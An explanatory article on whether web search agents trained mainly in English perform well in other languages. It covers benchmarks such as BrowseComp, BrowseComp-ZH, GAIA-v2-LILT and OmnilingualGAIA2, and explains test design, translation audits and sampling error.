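# Do web search agents trained in English work on other languages' webs?

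## What an English-trained web search agent is and what could fail in another language

A web search agent is a language model that answers questions by searching the web. It alternates between reasoning, sending queries to a search engine and reading pages until it gives an answer. These agents are meant for questions that a single search can't answer. OpenAI's Deep Research and Perplexity's Research mode are commercial examples, and Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, among others, publishes open ones.

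Developers train, tune and test most of these agents mainly on English. But many answers are on pages in other languages, such as a Korean newspaper archive or a Brazilian court's website, and many users do not ask in English. Some parts of the search skill carry over to other languages better than others, so this section describes the parts first.

### The loop, step by step

Most open agents follow a scheme that Yao, Zhao and colleagues set out in *ReAct* (2022). The model produces a thought, then an action, and receives an observation. A thought is a stretch of text that changes nothing in the outside world; it only joins the context, the text from which the model generates its next words. An action is a call to a tool, such as a search. The observation is whatever text the tool returns. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *WebExplorer*, write a whole run as

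$$H_T = (\tau_0, \alpha_0, o_0, \tau_1, \alpha_1, o_1, \ldots, \tau_T)$$

where $\tau$ is a thought, $\alpha$ an action and $o$ an observation. At step $t$ the model draws its next thought and action from a policy $\pi(\tau_t, \alpha_t \mid H_{t-1})$, which depends on everything that has happened so far. A mistake in step two is therefore still in the context at step twenty. The last round has a thought and no action, and that thought contains the answer.

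*WebGPT* (2021) describes a model that used text commands to search Bing, click links, scroll and quote extracts, and then wrote an answer from the quotations.

Here is an invented question (neither the book nor the film exists): *A former ferry ticket clerk won a regional literary prize in the 1980s for a novel about a flood. Who directed the film version?*

The agent first has to understand that the clerk and the novelist are the same person, that the prize went to the book, and that the answer is a director's name. It then writes a plan. The obvious plan is to find the novelist, then the novel, then the film, then the director. Starting from films about floods might be quicker, and a good plan includes that as a backup.

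The agent then writes a query. "Novelist former ferry ticket clerk flood novel prize" is a reasonable first attempt, though it will probably return a lot of news about ferries. The search tools used by Liu and colleagues and in *WebSailor-V2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) return ten Google results per query, each with a title, an address and a short snippet. The agent picks the pages to open from these results.

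When the agent in WebExplorer opens a page, a service called Jina fetches the content. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then reads it and answers a specific request from the agent, such as "which novels won this prize between 1980 and 1989?" The agent receives only this answer, not the page itself.

Suppose the reply includes a novel whose title means "flood". The novel fits the clues about the flood, the regional prize and the 1980s, but the agent has yet to confirm the ones about the ferry clerk and the film. It keeps track of this in its thoughts. Yao and colleagues list several uses for such thoughts, including splitting up the goal, extracting facts from results and rewording a failed search. The agent then finds an old interview that mentions the ticket office, gets the director's name from a film database, and answers. If the interview had mentioned a different job, the agent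 should have dropped the novel and searched again.

A search agent works within a limit called its search budget. Liu and colleagues let their trained agent make up to 100 rounds of tool calls within a context of 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). An agent that wastes queries in an unfamiliar language uses up its budget sooner.

### BrowseComp

Most of the later tests are based on BrowseComp, an English test that Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. It has 1,266 questions with short factual answers, and a language model marks the agent's final answer by comparing it with the reference. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the live web with a fixed document collection but keeps BrowseComp's instruction that the agent also state its confidence as a percentage.

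*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp, describes how the questions are written. The writer starts with the answer and adds conditions that make it hard to retrieve. Liu and colleagues reproduce an example that asks for a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, owes part of his backstory to selfless ascetics, is known for humour, and had a television show between the 1960s and the 1980s with fewer than 50 episodes. The answer is Plastic Man. A person who has the name can check every condition in a few minutes, but someone without it has almost nothing to type into a search box, because each condition fits a great many characters and only the combination narrows them down. Human annotators with two hours per question left more than half of BrowseComp unsolved.

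The method has two weaknesses. A writer who starts from the answer knows that it fits the question but can't be certain that no other answer does, so the marker may reject a different answer that is also correct. The questions are also unusual, and Liu and colleagues concede that such hard queries are rare in typical use. BrowseComp measures persistence and ingenuity in search, which everyday searches, such as looking up a bus timetable, rarely require.

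It also depends on how thoroughly the English web covers a subject. The Plastic Man question can be answered because people have catalogued American television in English, down to the number of episodes. A similar question about a Swahili radio serial might be unanswerable, however good the agent, because no page contains the answer.

### Three meanings of "English-trained"

People use the phrase for at least three things, and an agent can be English-trained by one of them and not by another.

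One is the language mix of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Alibaba's Qwen models, which underlie many open search agents, are plainly multilingual here. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3 learned from 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, where the previous generation covered 29 languages. (A count of languages says nothing about how much text each one contributed. The hundredth is unlikely to have got much.)

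Another is the language of the search training data. After pretraining, developers teach the model to use the tools, usually in two stages. Liu and colleagues first had their model imitate about 13,000 examples of successful search runs, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model tries questions by itself and receives a reward

$$R = 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}}$$

for well-formed tool calls and a right answer. The reward has no term for language. If English queries find nearly everything in the training questions, one would expect the model to learn to write English queries, and nothing in the formula would discourage it.

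*Search-R1* (2025) takes models that learned to read Chinese well in pretraining and trains them to search only in English. It starts from Qwen2.5 and trains on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two English question sets, with a 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia as the only searchable source. WebExplorer is probably similar, but this is less certain. It starts from Qwen3-8B and trains on roughly 40,000 questions built from Wikipedia entries, with three English BrowseComp questions as examples. The sample questions that Liu and colleagues print are all in English.

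The remaining meaning concerns the language of the standing prompt, the worked examples, and the tests whose scores developers watch while tuning. Yao and colleagues, for instance, wrote six example runs in English for HotpotQA and put them in the prompt. WebExplorer and WebSailor-V2 are not English-only in this sense, since both teams tracked BrowseComp-ZH alongside BrowseComp during reinforcement learning. The developers could therefore see the Chinese scores as they worked, which matters when citing those scores as evidence of transfer from English.

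For commercial agents, much of this is guesswork because their makers disclose little about training. The distinction still matters because each of the three meanings of "English-trained" implies different failures. An agent with little pretraining in a language will probably misread questions and pages. An agent whose search training was only in English will probably still understand them but choose worse queries and sites. The skill of splitting a question into clues and checking each one seems likely to carry over to another language, but knowledge of which words a useful page will contain does not.

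### Prompt, query and evidence language

Three more terms help distinguish the experiments. The **prompt language** is the language of the agent's instructions and question. The **query language** is the language of the queries the agent sends to the search engine. The **evidence language** is the language of the pages that contain the needed facts. For example, a user might ask the ferry-clerk question in Portuguese, the agent might search in English, and the facts might be on Korean pages.

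The user chooses the prompt language, and the evidence language depends on what is available on the web. Of the three languages, the agent controls only the query language, which it can change from one query to the next.

Studies differ in what they translate. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the same task in English, Chinese and a third language chosen for that task, translating both the question and the instruction. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the questions and answers in English and translates the documents. Both papers call their subject multilingual or cross-lingual search, but a result from one design does not predict the result of the other.

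### How a search tool ranks pages

The component that ranks documents for a query is the retriever, and there are two main kinds. A lexical retriever counts shared words. The standard one, BM25, gives document $d$ a score for query $q$ of

$$\sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/L\right)}$$

where $f(t,d)$ is how often the word $t$ occurs in the document, $\text{IDF}(t)$ is larger for rarer words, $|d|$ is the document's length, $L$ is the average length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. If the query is in English and the page in Korean, $f(t,d)$ is zero for nearly every word and so is the score. Only numbers and names in Latin letters can still match. A dense retriever instead uses a neural network to turn the query and each document into vectors, lists of numbers, and ranks documents by how close their vectors lie to the query's. If the network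 has learned from many languages, a sentence and its translation should land near each other, and no shared word is necessary. How near depends on how much text in each language the network learned from.

Outsiders cannot see how commercial search engines rank results. Chen and colleagues built a fixed collection partly because live search services are opaque in this way and change over time.

### Where a change of language can do harm

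If a user asks an agent the ferry-clerk question in Korean and the evidence is on Korean pages, the agent's loop can fail in at least six places.

**Understanding the question.** Korean sentences often omit the subject when context makes it clear, so the question may never state that the clerk and the prizewinner are the same person. An agent that misreads who is meant will search for the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in Chinese with implicit referents and idioms.

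**Wording the query.** Suppose the novel is called *Keunmul* (큰물), an old-fashioned word for a flood that literally means "big water". The everyday word is *hongsu* (홍수), so a query with *hongsu* shares no word with the title. If the agent searches in English, it has to guess whether a translator chose "The Flood", "High Water" or something else.

Good queries also draw on knowledge of how people phrase things. Li and colleagues show a 29-step run in which the agent had to identify an American company from clues about its customers, a lawsuit and a change of leadership. Broad queries about the lawsuit brought up McDonald's and FedEx. The agent then searched for the fragments "founder", "will become", "Chairman", "effective", "third quarter" and "2008", and found press releases from a company called FormFactor. The query worked because American corporate announcements use these stock phrases.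 A word-for-word Korean translation would help only if Korean companies used the equivalent phrases.

An agent could also fail in a simpler way, by never writing a Korean query even though it is able to write a good one. Zeng and colleagues separate multilingual competence from what they call multilingual search policy, the habits that determine which languages an agent searches in and when it switches.

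A search engine can't return a page it hasn't indexed, however the agent words its query. Zhou and colleagues describe Chinese information as scattered across platforms such as the encyclopedia Baidu Baike, the question-and-answer site Zhihu and government portals, and say that search engines often fail to index the deeper pages reliably. A tester who knows which page holds the answer can check for this problem by entering the page's exact title in the agent's search tool. If the page doesn't appear, the agent's queries are probably not the problem.

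The software that extracts a page's text may mangle an unfamiliar site, and the second model that summarises the text may be weaker in Korean than the agent is. Chen and colleagues pass on only the first 512 tokens of each document. Many models split Korean or Swahili into more tokens per sentence than English, so the same limit lets less of the page through. Lu and colleagues point out that even with a complete page, the agent has to pick out the relevant facts, match them to a question in another language, and keep track of which source supports which claim.

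**Matching names across scripts.** If the novelist's name is 박연실, English pages could spell it Park Yeon-sil, Pak Yŏnsil or Bak Yeonsil, depending on the romanisation system and her own preference. An agent that treats these as three people will never complete its tally. An agent could also merge two people whose different Korean names share a Latin spelling. Some people and places have no usable name in a given language. Zeng and colleagues build their test on entities that have names in some languages but none in Chinese or English, drawn from Wikidata, the structured database linked to Wikipedia.

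**Judging the answer.** The agent has to decide when it has enough evidence to stop, and thin results in an unfamiliar language may push it to answer early or to search until the budget runs out. Another model then marks the answer. If the reference has the director's name in Latin letters and the agent replies in Hangul, the Korean script, a marking model with poor Korean may score a correct answer as wrong. Lu and colleagues considered BrowseComp-Plus's marking models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1, unsuitable for their multilingual tests, so they switched to GPT-5.4 and rewrote its instructions. Scores alone don't distinguish marking errors from failed searches, so it is worth having someone who reads the language check a sample of the rejected answers before blaming the agent.

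## Designing a test that isolates the effect of language

If an agent answers 50% of the questions on an English test and 40% on a Korean one, it may be weaker in Korean. But the Korean questions may also be harder, the Korean web may contain less information, the search engine may cover fewer Korean pages, or the marking may be stricter. The two scores alone can't separate these causes. A tester's choice of questions and pages mostly determines how many of them can be ruled out.

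### Where the questions and pages come from

One option is to have people write questions in the language itself, from pages on that language's web. BrowseComp-ZH does this for Chinese and K-BrowseComp does it for Korean. Such a test reflects the sites, phrasing and gaps of the local web, so it is the best guide to how well an agent will serve, for example, a Korean user asking a Korean question. But the questions have no English equivalents, so the difference between an agent's BrowseComp and K-BrowseComp scores reflects both the effect of language and the two teams' different choices of questions. Natively written questions are better for comparing two agents, or one agent with two search engines, on the same Korean set.

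A tester can instead translate an English test. Every question then exists in both languages, as in MARCA, a web search test in English and Portuguese, so the tester can compare results question by question. However, the tester can't tell from the score whether an error came from the translation or the agent. Translation also leaves the subject matter unchanged, so an agent given a Korean question about American television can translate it back into English and search as usual.

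The third design replaces the web with a fixed set of translated documents, as in Lu and colleagues' XBCP. The tester knows which documents support each answer, and the same facts exist in every language. But no real web consists of translations of the same documents. A Korean page translated from English keeps the English page's choice of facts and probably much of its phrasing, so a query that an English-trained agent translates word for word may match it better than it would match a page originally written in Korean.

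Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *MAPS*. They translated only the prompt and left the tools and pages in English. One of their four test sets is GAIA, which has 165 questions based on real-world tasks for a general assistant, often involving web search. An open search agent running on OpenAI's o1 scored 47.4% in English and averaged 35.8% over 11 other languages. On mathematics problems, where most of the text is notation, the same agent scored almost as well in the other languages as in English.

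When Hofman and colleagues translated the GAIA prompts back into English before the agent saw them, the average score rose to 42%. They attribute the remaining five-point shortfall to limits in how agents reason across languages. But the agent was reading English in this condition, so the shortfall more likely comes from what the two translations lost, or from damaged answer keys.

### The language gap and the carried-over gain

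The language gap for a language $\ell$ is the difference in accuracy $A$ when questions, tools and search budget are otherwise the same:

$$\text{gap}_\ell = A_{\text{English}} - A_\ell$$

Hofman and colleagues use a version that subtracts the mean of all the other languages. This is a useful summary, but a mean gap of 12 points could come from a gap of 12 in every language, or from 3 in Spanish and 21 in Hindi.

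To find out how much English search training helps in another language, a tester needs four scores, from the model before and after training in both languages:

$$\text{carried-over gain}_\ell = \frac{A_\ell^{\text{trained}} - A_\ell^{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{English}}^{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{English}}^{\text{base}}}$$

In a hypothetical example, training on English searches raises a model's accuracy from 20% to 50% in English and from 15% to 40% in Korean. The carried-over gain is 25/30, or 0.83, so most of the benefit reached Korean. Korean users get 25 more correct answers per hundred questions, but the language gap doubled from 5 points to 10, so someone who looked only at the gap would conclude that training had been bad for them.

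*How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) applies the same ratio to mathematics under the name "raw-gain ratio". Its main measure instead uses relative gains, which are very sensitive to small changes when the base score is low. If Swahili rises from 2% to 6% and English rises from 40% to 60%, the relative gains are 200% and 50%. Their ratio is 4, which would suggest that the training worked four times better in Swahili. The raw-gain ratio is 4/20, or 0.2.

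The choice of base model also matters. If the model can't operate the search tools, both base scores are near zero, and the ratio is roughly trained Korean accuracy divided by trained English accuracy. That ratio also reflects everything the model learned about Korean in pretraining, so it is a poor measure of the effect of search training.

A related comparison is between the carried-over gain and the gain from training in the target language. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on reasoning puzzles, reports that training on French puzzles raised French scores by 25.6 points, averaged over nine models. Training only on Spanish puzzles raised French scores by 1.0 point less. Training in the target language made more difference for Swahili and Telugu. The puzzles don't involve search, but a developer deciding whether to pay for Korean search data would want this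 comparison as well as the carried-over gain.

### Sampling error with 70 and 300 questions

A test set is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, and another sample would give another score. For right-or-wrong marks, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent questions as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

and 1.96 standard errors either side make a 95% interval. If the English and Korean questions are unrelated, the error of the gap combines both, $\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{English}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{Korean}}^2}$.

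Pairing reduces it. A question that is hard in English tends to be hard in Korean, and when the tester subtracts one result from the other for each question, that shared difficulty cancels. Only the questions with different results in the two languages matter. If $b$ questions are right only in English and $c$ only in Korean,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

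Take the agent with 50% in English and 40% in Korean. Suppose that on 70 questions it gets 12 right only in English and 5 only in Korean, and that on 300 the counts are 51 and 21. The 95% margins, in percentage points, are:

| Questions | English score alone | 10-point gap, unrelated questions | 10-point gap, paired questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | ±11.7 | ±16.4 | ±11.3 |
| 300 | ±5.7 | ±7.9 | ±5.4 |

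With 70 questions, even the paired gap is compatible with no gap. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars of this kind are usually too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, so the true uncertainty is probably a little larger. An exact version of McNemar's test avoids this problem by using only the questions answered correctly in one language but not the other. If language made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would occur about 14% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 51 to 21 would occur less than 0.1% of the time.

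The carried-over gain is even less certain, because it is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. If a model's results before and after training have a correlation of 0.5 and the two gains are independent, the margin around the invented 0.83 is roughly ±0.22 with 300 questions and ±0.45 with 70. Seventy questions are therefore too few to distinguish a gain that mostly carried over from one that mostly didn't.

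Running each question several times helps, since agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest difference that a test would detect 80% of the time falls from 13.2 points to 7.5 when each question is run ten times instead of once. However, neither repeats nor translations count as new questions. Miller reanalysed a mathematics test of 250 questions, each in ten languages, and the standard error was 0.86 points when he treated them as 2,500 separate questions and 1.62 when he grouped the translations of each question.

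A tester who compares ten languages with English at the usual 5% threshold has about a 40% chance of at least one false positive, if the tests are independent. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes standard corrections for this, such as Holm's.

### GAIA-v2-LILT

Adding more questions to a test does not make up for bad translations. In *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) re-audited the machine-translated GAIA questions from MAPS in Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese, with 165 questions in each language. They found stilted translations and a few much worse ones, including a "German" question that was in Italian and contained the answer.

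Their main concern is what they call functional alignment, meaning that the translated answer must still answer the translated question. The answer to one GAIA question is CUB, the Olympic country code for Cuba, but machine translation turned it into the Arabic for "lion cub". The opposite error is leaving something in English that should change. German chess players write the move Rd5 as Td5, because the German word for rook is *Turm*, so a correct German answer is marked wrong if the answer key still has Rd5.

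**Cultural alignment** covers places, units, rules and customs. A question about returning bottles on an American road trip became one about Korean routes, with metric units, a Korean recycling reward and a date when that reward was available. Where a country had no equivalent, the reviewers kept the American setting.

**Difficulty calibration** means checking whether the task is still as hard as the original. One English riddle, for example, is written backwards. The Korean draft reversed only the English clue word, which made the riddle much easier to read, so the reviewers reversed the whole Korean sentence. Reviewers also had to check the solving process themselves, for example by searching the local web, because a question gets harder if few pages in the language cover it.

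The review began with simple scripts that checked the language of each question, looked for leaked answers and confirmed that numbers and addresses were preserved. Separate language-model judges then gave yes-or-no verdicts on fluency, accuracy, cultural fit and whether the question and answer matched. A bilingual linguist checked each task with these warnings on screen, and a second linguist and a machine learning researcher reviewed the result. The share of tasks they changed ranged from 81% in German to 100% in Hindi. Native speakers working with Hofman and colleagues had earlier judged 94.2% of the translations they sampled across MAPS answerable, though many of the reviewers' later edits were stylistic.

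Kim and colleagues then ran the same search agent with three models on both versions. In English, GPT-5.4 scored 66.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 79.4%. Scores in the other languages all rose after the audit. GPT-5.4's score in Korean, for instance, went from 33.3% to 62.4%. The table shows the gap to English in percentage points before and after the audit.

| Language | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
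|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 34.6 → 19.4 | 39.3 → 21.8 | 47.3 → 30.3 |
| German | 19.4 → 3.1 | 24.2 → 7.2 | 29.7 → 12.7 |
| Hindi | 32.1 → 6.7 | 35.7 → 10.3 | 49.7 → 17.0 |
| Korean | 33.4 → 4.3 | 39.3 → 9.1 | 46.1 → 20.6 |
| Portuguese | 19.4 → 8.5 | 25.4 → 8.4 | 30.3 → 16.4 |

After people repaired the questions, the average gap to English across the five languages shrank from 27.8 points to 8.4 for GPT-5.4, from 32.8 to 11.4 for Gemini and from 40.6 to 19.4 for Claude. The repairs therefore removed between half and 70% of the apparent language gap. The remaining gaps vary a lot. GPT-5.4's 3.1-point gap in German is well within the sampling error for 165 questions, while Claude's 30.3-point gap in Arabic is far outside it.

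The breakdown by type of error is probably the most useful part for a tester with little money. When the linguists had flagged a mismatch between question and answer, Gemini's result changed between versions 67.9% of the time. For fluency problems, the most common flag, it changed 40.6% of the time. These rates don't isolate the effect of each repair, because tasks often had several problems at once and an agent's results vary between runs anyway. Still, a tester who can afford to check only one thing should check the answer key.

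Cultural alignment makes it harder to isolate the effect of language. The Korean bottle question now depends on Korean facts and Korean pages, so it is no longer the same question as the English one. It better tests what a Korean user needs but is less suitable for a paired comparison with English. A tester could mark such questions and report the gap with and without them. Kim and colleagues also left attachments in English and didn't run agents as part of the review. Running them might have exposed questions whose evidence the search tool couldn't reach.

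### OmnilingualGAIA2

*OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) went further and translated the agent's whole environment. Unlike GAIA, GAIA2 sets its tasks on a simulated phone, with apps such as email and a calendar that hold an invented person's data. The agent searches only within those apps and never uses the open web. The results are therefore evidence about how well an agent understands instructions, uses tools and matches names, but not about whether it finds Korean newspapers.

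A language model, Gemma-4-31B, translated the tasks, the app contents and the expected actions into ten languages. It used a shared list of terms so that an event had the same name in the task and in the calendar. The test has 160 tasks for each of four skills: carrying out instructions, searching, adapting to changes and handling ambiguity. The main score, pass@3, counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

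All seven agents did worse outside English, by 8.8 points on average for Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 18.4 for Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model. The gaps below are in points, averaged over the four skills.

| Language | Claude 4.7 Opus | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3.4 | 8.2 | 14.7 |
| Indonesian | 6.7 | 7.9 | 15.8 |
| Portuguese | 7.5 | 7.6 | 15.5 |
| Turkish | 7.8 | 8.6 | 19.7 |
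| French | 8.3 | 8.3 | 15.2 |
| German | 11.3 | 7.6 | 15.9 |
| Italian | 11.3 | 7.6 | 16.1 |
| Hindi | 10.1 | 12.6 | 28.3 |
| Chinese | 11.3 | 14.4 | 18.4 |
| Japanese | 13.3 | 17.1 | 24.4 |

Chinese, Japanese and Hindi mostly score lowest, although Chinese has plenty of training text. Larger models didn't close the gap with English either. Across four sizes of Qwen-3.5, the gap was 8.1 points for the smallest model and 12.7 for the largest. But the average outside English still rose by about 9 points between those two models, compared with 14 in English, so the other languages gained about two thirds as much as English did. This is the same pattern as in the invented Korean example.

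Caciolai and colleagues also tried to identify the cause of the gap, but only for Claude 4.7 Opus. A language model compared failed runs with successful English runs of the same task and assigned each failure a cause. After weighting, 55% of the gap came from the agent, 35% from translation and 10% from the marking. Human reviewers agreed with 128 of 140 verdicts, but with only 15 of 22 in Japanese.

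The abstract also gives 6.4% as a lower bound for translation contamination. This is the share of all 6,056 combinations of task and language in which a bad translation made the task unsolvable, not a share of the gap.

The 55% also doesn't apply neatly to the pass@3 scores in the table, because it describes individual failed runs. A mistranslated task fails every time, whereas an agent's mistake often spoils only one attempt out of three, which pass@3 doesn't count as a failure. Among tasks that Claude always solved in English and never in the other language, translation caused roughly 55% of the failures and the agent 33%. By the published counts, bad translations spoiled about 320 combinations that Claude had solved at least once in English, or about 5% of all 6,056. The pass@3 gap on the same runs was about 8 points, so translation could explain more than half of it, though Claude might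 have failed some of those tasks anyway.

Some of these defects are very hard to fix with better translation. One task tells the agent to delete "my contact from the US" when there are two such contacts. In English, the singular conflicts with there being two, and the agent asked which one to delete. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian have no articles and needn't mark the plural, so in those languages the agent read the phrase as covering both contacts and deleted them. The reviewers counted this as a translation defect, but one could equally call it a difference between the languages, since a Japanese user might well phrase the request that way.

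### Judging answers across scripts

GAIA's marking compares strings after ignoring spaces, capitalisation and punctuation, which works for a number but fails when the reference answer is Park Yeon-sil and the agent replies 박연실. The simplest remedy is a list of accepted answers for each question, with the name in its own script, the usual romanisations and any established local form. If the question requires a particular form, such as a country code, the list should include only that form.

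A marking model is more flexible but makes its own errors. Caciolai and colleagues noticed that GAIA2's marking prompts contained only English examples, which could lead the model to reject good answers in other languages, so they rewrote the prompts. They then took 153 runs that people had already marked in English, translated them and had the model mark them again. A faithful translation shouldn't change the verdict, so any new disagreement must come from the marking model or the translation. Agreement with the human verdicts, corrected for chance so that 1 is perfect, was 0.97 in English and Chinese, 0.90 in Hindi and 0.89 in Turkish. Script alone doesn't explain these differences, since Turkish uses the Latin alphabet and Chinese doesn't.

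A tester can easily copy this procedure, but it won't catch every marking error, because translated runs are tidier than what agents write, which may mix scripts in one sentence. In real runs, the marking model twice rejected a Japanese answer for leaving out the currency, then accepted another with the same omission. It also rejected a Spanish run for misspelling "Dupont", which the agent had spelled correctly.

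Agents make script errors themselves, and a marking model should mark those as wrong. In 939 Chinese, Hindi and Japanese tasks, Caciolai and colleagues found 88 failures related to script. In the most common kind, Claude searched for a name in one script when the app stored it in another, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that both forms existed.

### What to hold constant

The order matters here, because a mistake in an early step spoils the later ones.

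1. **The language that varies.** Change the prompt, query or evidence language, one at a time, and write down the other two. If the agent chooses its own query language, log it.
2. **The questions.** Use the same questions in both languages. Have a native speaker check the answer key first, then culture and difficulty, and mark every question whose facts have changed.
3. **The agent.** Keep the model version, reasoning settings, standing prompt and worked examples the same. For a carried-over gain, the base and trained models also need the same tools.
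4. **The search engine and the date.** Fix the engine, its location and language settings, and the number of results. On the live web, alternate between languages so that both see it in the same week.
5. **The page reader.** Keep the extraction software and the summarising model the same, and check that they return usable text in both languages.
6. **The search budget.** Count searches and opened pages rather than tokens alone. With a limit of 131,000 tokens, Caciolai and colleagues saw up to 20% of Chinese runs, 34% of Japanese and 44% of Hindi ones cut off, and had to rerun those that failed for that reason with more room.
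7. **The marking.** Use one marking model and one set of rules for accepted spellings, and have someone who reads the language check a sample of both accepted and rejected answers.
8. **The runs.** Give each question the same number of attempts in each language. Separate crashes from wrong answers, since a server fault can wipe out most of one language's results.
9. **The analysis.** Before looking at any scores, decide on the number of questions and the smallest gap worth detecting. Compare paired results, group all translations of a question together and correct for the number of languages.

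## Scores on questions written for the Chinese and Korean web

The tests BrowseComp-ZH and K-BrowseComp were written in Chinese and Korean and have no English versions, so they can't directly measure the gap between languages. People still compare their scores with scores on BrowseComp, which is in English. In these comparisons, some models appear to search better in Chinese than in English, while the strongest models appear to lose about half their ability or more in Korean. Both impressions depend heavily on the conditions of each run.

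### BrowseComp-ZH

Zhou and colleagues gave several reasons for not translating BrowseComp. Translated questions often read unnaturally and make poor search queries. English questions also rely on sites such as Wikipedia and IMDb, whose Chinese equivalents are missing or structured differently. Translation can also make a question too easy, because its clues become keywords that match a page directly. These concerns are sensible, but nobody tested them by running the same agents on a translated sample. Two of the problems would also have opposite effects, since unnatural wording should make a question harder and keyword matches should make it easier.

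Ten annotators with master's degrees or doctorates wrote the questions. One question asks for a television drama whose second female lead entered show business in 1993, whose female lead is now married to a man from Huzhou, and whose male lead appeared on the Spring Festival Gala six years later. Searching for any one of these clues alone doesn't help much in finding the answer, *Love of Parents*.

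The writers tried three keyword combinations on each of Baidu, Bing and Google, and revised any question whose answer appeared on a first page of results. They also revised questions that both GPT-4o and DeepSeek, with web search on, answered easily. This produced 480 questions. Other annotators then spent up to ten minutes on each question, using a search engine, and the team dropped the 76 they solved. Several strong AI systems answered the remaining 404, and annotators checked whether any answer that differed from the reference answer also met all the question's conditions. They rejected 115 questions as ambiguous, which left 289.

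More than a quarter of the questions that had passed every earlier check had a second valid answer, which is a concern for anyone writing such a test in a new language. The check that found these answers only catches alternatives that one of the AI systems produced, and Zhou and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee that each question has only one answer.

In April 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research scored highest, at 42.9%. Without web access, GPT-4o scored 6.2% and Llama 4 scored 4.8%. These scores are out of date, but two of the results still affect how to interpret newer ones.

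OpenAI's o1 scored 29.1% on this test without web access, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.3%, so a model can answer a fair share of the questions from memory. Part of any score therefore reflects what the model already knows about Chinese films, art and geography, and an agent with a good memory and mediocre search skills could do quite well.

DeepSeek's models scored lower with web search than without it. DeepSeek-R1 answered 23.2% of the questions correctly from memory, but only 7.6% as a chat product with search turned on. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering, fell from 8.7% to 4.8%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that unreliable pages overrode what the model correctly remembered. DeepSeek's product retrieved pages only once per question, as did Moonshot's Kimi (8.0%) and Tencent's Yuanbao (12.2%). Products that searched repeatedly did better. ByteDance's Doubao scored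 26.0% in its deep search mode, and Perplexity's Research mode scored 22.6%.

The drop for DeepSeek-R1 is probably real but overstated. The models without web access were told to give a concrete answer from memory instead of refusing, but the chat products weren't. The question writers also used DeepSeek with search on to filter out easy questions, which biases the question set against that setup.

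### English and Chinese scores side by side

By 2026, scores on the Chinese test were much higher. *SearchArt* (2026), a paper on training search agents, lists scores on both tests for several general models. The table leaves out agents fine-tuned on search data.

| Model | BrowseComp (%) | BrowseComp-ZH (%) | Chinese minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7 | 75.3 | −7.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 76.1 | +10.3 |
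| DeepSeek-V3.2, lower English score | 51.4 | 65.0 | +13.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, higher English score | 67.6 | 65.0 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.2 | 60.2 | −13.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 appears twice because it has two English scores. According to *LongSeeker* (2026), the higher one comes from runs with context management, which lets an agent clear old material from its context and keep searching. The Chinese score comes from runs without it, so the lower English score, 51.4%, is probably the fairer comparison. The model's Chinese score is 13.6 points above that score and slightly below the higher one.

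The comparison for DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a similar problem. Its English score matches the one that DeepSeek published in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) for the highest reasoning setting. The model scored 53.5% at the next setting down. *SearchArt* marks the Chinese score with a different footnote, and that score appears to come from the team's own run. If that run used less reasoning than DeepSeek's, the 13-point shortfall could shrink or reverse when both scores use the same setting.

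GPT-5.4 beats GPT-5.2 by 16.9 points in English but trails it by 0.8 in Chinese. The Chinese gap is well within sampling error for 289 questions. OpenAI's progress on English search may not have improved Chinese search, or the runs may not be comparable, since the two models' scores have different footnote marks.

Even with identical settings, a higher Chinese score wouldn't show that the search skill had transferred perfectly. Suppose an agent loses 10 points when it works in Chinese, but the Chinese questions are easy enough to add 20. It would score 10 points higher in Chinese despite the loss.

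Such differences in difficulty can be large on factual recall tests. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that GPT-5.4 scores 45.3% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short English questions, and 76.8% on Chinese-SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 46.2% and 76.4%. The Chinese questions must be easier for these models, since it would be strange for two American models to know far more in Chinese than in English.

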